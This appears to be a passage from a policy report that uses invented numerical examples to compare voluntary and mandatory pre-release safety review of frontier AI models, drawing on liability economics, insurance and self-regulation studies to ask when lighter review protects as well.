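People may check less under an approval requirement, since an unsafe model isn't supposed to reach them. That is sensible if the authority is strict, and refusals are some of the best evidence of strictness. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a strict authority refuses 80% of those, and a lax one refuses nothing. The strict authority has a 66% chance of approving all of its first five models, but only an 8% chance of approving all of its first 30. A long run of approvals should therefore worry people, unless developers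 have been repairing or withdrawing their weakest models before the decision. For people to tell these cases apart, the authority would have to publish how many applications it received and how many developers changed or withdrew, which China's regulator doesn't do.

A visible refusal without published evidence doesn't help people judge who is right. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. The government led 30% to 14%, but 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Republicans favored the government 38% to 9%, so some answers may have reflected loyalty to the administration.

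Reviewers can publish much of their work without giving attackers instructions. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that reviewers register their planned tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings. They also want a register of models, so that users can match a review to the system they are using. Over time, a reviewer could add a list of the flaws found in models after it had passed them. That record would help the public more than a seal of approval, because a careless reviewer would find it much harder to imitate.

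## Calculating when lighter review protects as well

A stricter scheme is worth having if the extra harm it prevents exceeds its extra cost. People who argue about mandatory review often disagree about just one of the numbers in that comparison, and a simple calculation can show which one. The example below is original to this report, and its inputs are invented.

The formula used so far gives the chance of stopping one dangerous model. To compare schemes across an industry, let *s* be the share of the total risk that developers submit to review, so that a dangerous model counts for more than a harmless one. A developer outside the rules counts as not submitting, which makes *c* unnecessary. As before, *f* is the chance that reviewers find the danger and *a* the chance that a finding leads to its removal. The share of expected harm that the scheme prevents is

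*s* × *f* × *a*.

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected harm of $1 billion.

Each value is conditional on the step before it. Suppose an open developer and a guarded one carry equal risk and both submit their models. Reviewers find 80% of the dangers at the open developer, which fixes 90% of those. They find 20% at the guarded developer, which fixes 30%. Review therefore prevents 72% of the harm at the open developer and 6% at the guarded one, or 39% overall. Multiplying the simple averages, 50% found and 60% fixed, would give 30%. The correct value for *a* is the share of all findings that developers fix, which is 78%.

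### A frontier example

Suppose that under a voluntary scheme, frontier developers submit models that account for 90% of the risk, reviewers find 60% of the dangers in those models, and developers act on 70% of the findings. A mandatory scheme uses the same testers and tests but raises the first figure to 98% and the last to 95%. The table also includes two less favourable cases.

| Scheme | *s* | *f* | *a* | Harm prevented |
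|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Mandatory | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 56% |
| Voluntary, with the riskiest developer staying out | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 25% |
| Mandatory, with weaker tests | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 28% |

The mandatory scheme prevents about 18 percentage points more of the expected harm than the ordinary voluntary one. If it costs $200 million more a year, its added benefit exceeds its added cost once expected harm is above $200 million ÷ 0.18, or about $1.1 billion a year. The cost must include delays to useful products. If those delays cost customers another $1 billion a year, the break-even point rises to about $6.7 billion.

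Most of the gap comes from the last step, acting on findings. Raising only the share of risk submitted, to 98%, would increase the harm prevented from 38% to 41%, while raising only the share of serious findings acted on, to 95%, would increase it to 51%. A government could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping review voluntary and giving itself the power to hold back a release after a serious finding. But developers might stop submitting models to avoid that power. If the share of risk submitted fell below about 66%, the public would be less protected than before.

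It is hard to establish whether real expected harm is above $1.1 billion. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much cybercrime would increase if the public had ordinary access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They start with about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage and divide it among types of attack. For each type, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without the model. The difference comes to $67.9 billion a year. If the mandatory scheme prevented another 18% of that, it would save about $12 billion at a cost of $200 million.

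Such a large saving is unlikely. Anterola and colleagues set most of the inputs themselves, and their starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out how the same model would help defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature, but excluding those crimes would still leave $18 billion. More importantly, their figure compares public access with no access, and a review that fixes some flaws before launch would leave much of that harm in place. The estimate is reasonable evidence that cyber harm alone could exceed $1.1 billion, but it is a poor guide to how much a review would save.

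### When the riskiest developer stays out

When nine of ten developers take part, *s* is 0.9 only if the one that refuses carries 10% of the risk. If it carries 40%, *s* falls to 0.6 and voluntary review prevents only 25% of the harm. Assuming a legal duty would still cover 98% of the risk, the mandatory scheme is now worth its cost once expected harm exceeds about $650 million.

The refusal also changes which power is most useful. A duty to submit would raise the harm prevented from 25% to 41%, while a power to act on findings would raise it only to 34%, because it wouldn't apply to the developer outside the scheme. Officials therefore need to know which developers have refused and how capable their models are, as well as how many have joined.

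*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding among the challenges for self-regulation. In AI review, these would mean that the wrong companies join, companies become less careful after joining, and companies outside the scheme benefit from its members' reputation. None of these problems would show up in a participation rate.

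### A small developer with a weaker model

The result is different for a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier. Suppose the model's expected harm is $5 million a year and the chance that the developer volunteers for review is only 20%. With the same tests and responses as before, voluntary review prevents about 8% of the harm and mandatory review 56%. Mandatory review therefore prevents about $2.4 million more harm a year. If it costs an extra $3 million a year, requiring it leaves the public $600,000 worse off.

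Voluntary review is adequate here only in the comparative sense, since it prevents just 8% of the harm. A cheaper mandatory test might do better than either scheme. If a short test cost $1 million more than voluntary review and found 40% of dangers instead of 60%, it would prevent about 37% of the harm. That is worth about $1.4 million more than what voluntary review prevents, for a net gain of $400,000.

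The answer also depends on the developer's next model. If its expected harm were $50 million, the full mandatory review would save about $24 million more than voluntary review for the same $3 million. An exemption for small developers should therefore end once a developer's models become more dangerous, even if the developer is still small.

### When the mandatory test is worse

The frontier example assumes that reviewers find as much in a mandatory review as in a voluntary one. They may find less if the agency is short of staff or if developers provide only the access that the law requires. If *f* falls to 0.3, the mandatory scheme prevents 28% of the harm, compared with 38% under the voluntary scheme, and still costs more.

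Mandatory review prevents less harm than voluntary review once *f* falls below about 0.41, even with nearly full submission and strong powers. If expected harm is $2 billion and mandatory review costs $200 million more, its reviewers must find at least 51% of dangers to justify the extra cost. A government considering a legal duty should therefore first check that its testers would keep the access they now have.

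### When liability can do part of the work

A developer may also take care because it expects to pay for any harm it causes. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares this incentive with safety rules that apply before an accident. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the developer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

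Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out the argument mathematically. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

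*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The two expressions are the same if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company takes too little care. Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator can't observe how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard based on the average, which is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

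In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires about $86 of care. Liability alone works better than that standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

Using both a standard and liability is often best. Liability lowers the best standard for the companies with $80,000 from $86 to $70, because the prospect of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the minimum. Liability is too weak to add anything for the companies with $60,000, so their standard stays at $86. By the same reasoning, an AI law could require a fairly modest review if developers also faced a credible prospect of paying for harm.

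The prospect of paying damages is weakest as a deterrent to the largest disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $20 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued over $100 billion of harm expects to pay $10 billion, a tenth of the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors, but Trout was unsure how investors would react to such a liability.

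Developers may not take enough care even if they can pay for the harm they cause. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that the race for market share weakens developers' concern about rare catastrophes, because preventing them brings no reliable competitive advantage. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, which would have its own reasons to inspect developers, although nobody can insure commercially against human extinction.

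Some of Shavell's other conditions favour liability for AI, and others favour regulation. A developer usually knows its model better than the government does, which favours liability. But the government may know more about who would misuse the model. In an extension of Shavell's economic model, regulation does better when the regulator knows that the danger is much greater than companies think. Victims may also be unable to trace a cyberattack or a weapon to the AI model used to create it.

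Liability is cheaper than review in one respect, because courts act only after harm occurs, while reviewers must examine many models that would never have caused harm. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

Liability therefore supports light review well when the possible harm is modest and traceable and the developer could pay for it. It is a poor substitute for strict review of catastrophic risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that liability can't prevent every harm because it applies after the harm has occurred.

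### Conditions for lighter review

With $2 billion of expected harm, the mandatory scheme in the frontier example prevents about $360 million more harm than the voluntary one and costs $200 million more. After accounting for that cost, the voluntary scheme would do as well if developers acted on 85% of findings instead of 70%, or if better access let its reviewers find 73% of dangers while the mandatory scheme's reviewers still found 60%. Full participation alone would not be enough, because voluntary review would then prevent only 42% of the harm.

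Lighter review can protect as well as heavier review when the riskiest developers take part, reviewers have deep access, and developers act on what reviewers find. A weakness in one of these may be tolerable if the others are strong. But a scheme fails if no one looks for problems or developers ignore the findings, however strong its other parts are.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had many members but weak checks. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 American plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kinds of company that chose to join. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee more than comparable plants outside the programme. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others. Because the programme had no outside certification until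 2002, these results are a poor guide to schemes with independent testers.

A developer's record can help determine whether it gets lighter review. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes research by Toffel and Short on facilities that promised the EPA they would police themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards. The evidence of improvement was strong for facilities with good compliance records, but the researchers found no such improvement at those with poor records. An AI scheme could similarly reserve shorter reviews for developers that had promptly fixed problems found in earlier reviews, and withdraw them if the developers stopped doing so.

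The possible harm also needs to be limited and reversible. A developer can limit it by restricting who uses the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate that effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of ordinary public access to bring their estimate of cyber harm below $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, the stricter scheme in the frontier example would prevent an extra $180 million of harm for $200 million, so voluntary review would be slightly better value. Someone would still have to check that the restrictions worked, since account theft or weak identity checks could defeat them.

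The last condition is that officials have stricter powers available, so that a developer can't ignore a serious finding. How officials use those powers matters, because Short and Toffel found weaker follow-through on promises made under an explicit threat of penalties. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* interprets that research to mean that regulators' attention is more effective than their threats. The best arrangement may be frequent testing, backed by a power to suspend that the law defines in advance and officials rarely mention.

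### Irreversible harm and uncertain probabilities

Expected harm is an average, which is a reasonable guide when losses are small enough to recover from. A country can absorb a series of $10 million losses, compare them with the cost of review and tighten its rules if the losses grow, but it may not get that chance after an engineered pandemic.

Suppose each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and developers release 30 models a year for ten years. Without review, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. Voluntary review that prevents 38% of the risk lowers this to 17%, and mandatory review that prevents 56% lowers it to 12%. Mandatory review is better, but a country might reasonably find 12% intolerable. Neither scheme would then be adequate in the absolute sense, and the country would need better tests or fewer releases.

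The calculation also requires a probability that people may be unable to estimate. A $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $1 billion a year if its annual chance is 1 in 100, but only $10 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks the two estimates equally likely would use $505 million, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. The choice of scheme then depends mainly on how much weight that person gives the higher estimate. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to justify a numerical threshold.

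When the probability of a disaster is hard to estimate, analysts can instead calculate the break-even probability, above which mandatory review is worth its cost. In the frontier example, this is about 1 in 90 per year for a $100 billion disaster. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is higher or lower than 1 in 90.

The other inputs are uncertain too, but officials can measure some of them. They could hide known flaws in test models and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers found six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would be about 26% to 88%. The break-even point in the frontier example could then be anywhere from about $760 million to $2.5 billion. Planting a hundred flaws would narrow the range considerably, although real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones.

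### Signs that a voluntary scheme should become mandatory

In February 2024 the British government argued in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* for future binding requirements on the most advanced general-purpose AI. The law firm White & Case reported that the government expected to legislate if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially and companies' voluntary measures were out of proportion to the risks. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, quoted the government's wording for the second condition, "deemed incommensurate to the risk". Britain's testing scheme is still voluntary. The government's conditions are sensible, but they make legislation easy to postpone because people can always disagree about what is proportionate.

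More useful signs would be events that outsiders can observe or count.

| Sign | Why it favours a legal duty |
|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a model without submitting it, or submits it too late for testers to finish | The unreviewed model may carry much of the total risk |
| Developers repair fewer than 85% of serious findings before release | Voluntary action is too weak to match the stricter scheme |
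| Developers withhold versions without safeguards, or shorten the testing period | A law could restore the access |
| A developer prepares to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous ability | Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards |
| Many more companies reach the frontier | One refusal is less likely to provoke a response, so more developers may risk it |

The 85% figure comes from the frontier example with $2 billion of expected harm, so a real scheme would need to calculate its own figure. Results from a small sample can also be misleading. If developers truly repaired 85% of serious findings, they would still have about a 7% chance of repairing 14 or fewer of the next 20. One poor year is therefore a reason to investigate, and two in a row are a strong reason to act. A single refusal by a leading developer could justify acting at once, because the model it withholds from review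 may be the most dangerous one.

A danger that reviewers missed is a more ambiguous sign. If the developer withheld a version of the model or an important record, a legal right of access might have helped. If the testers had everything they needed and still missed the danger, the government should fund better tests before making them compulsory.

Lawmakers could write the signs into the original law and name an official who must respond within a set period, either by imposing the duty or by publishing reasons for not imposing it. That official should not run the testing agency, because that agency depends on developers' goodwill while the scheme is voluntary.
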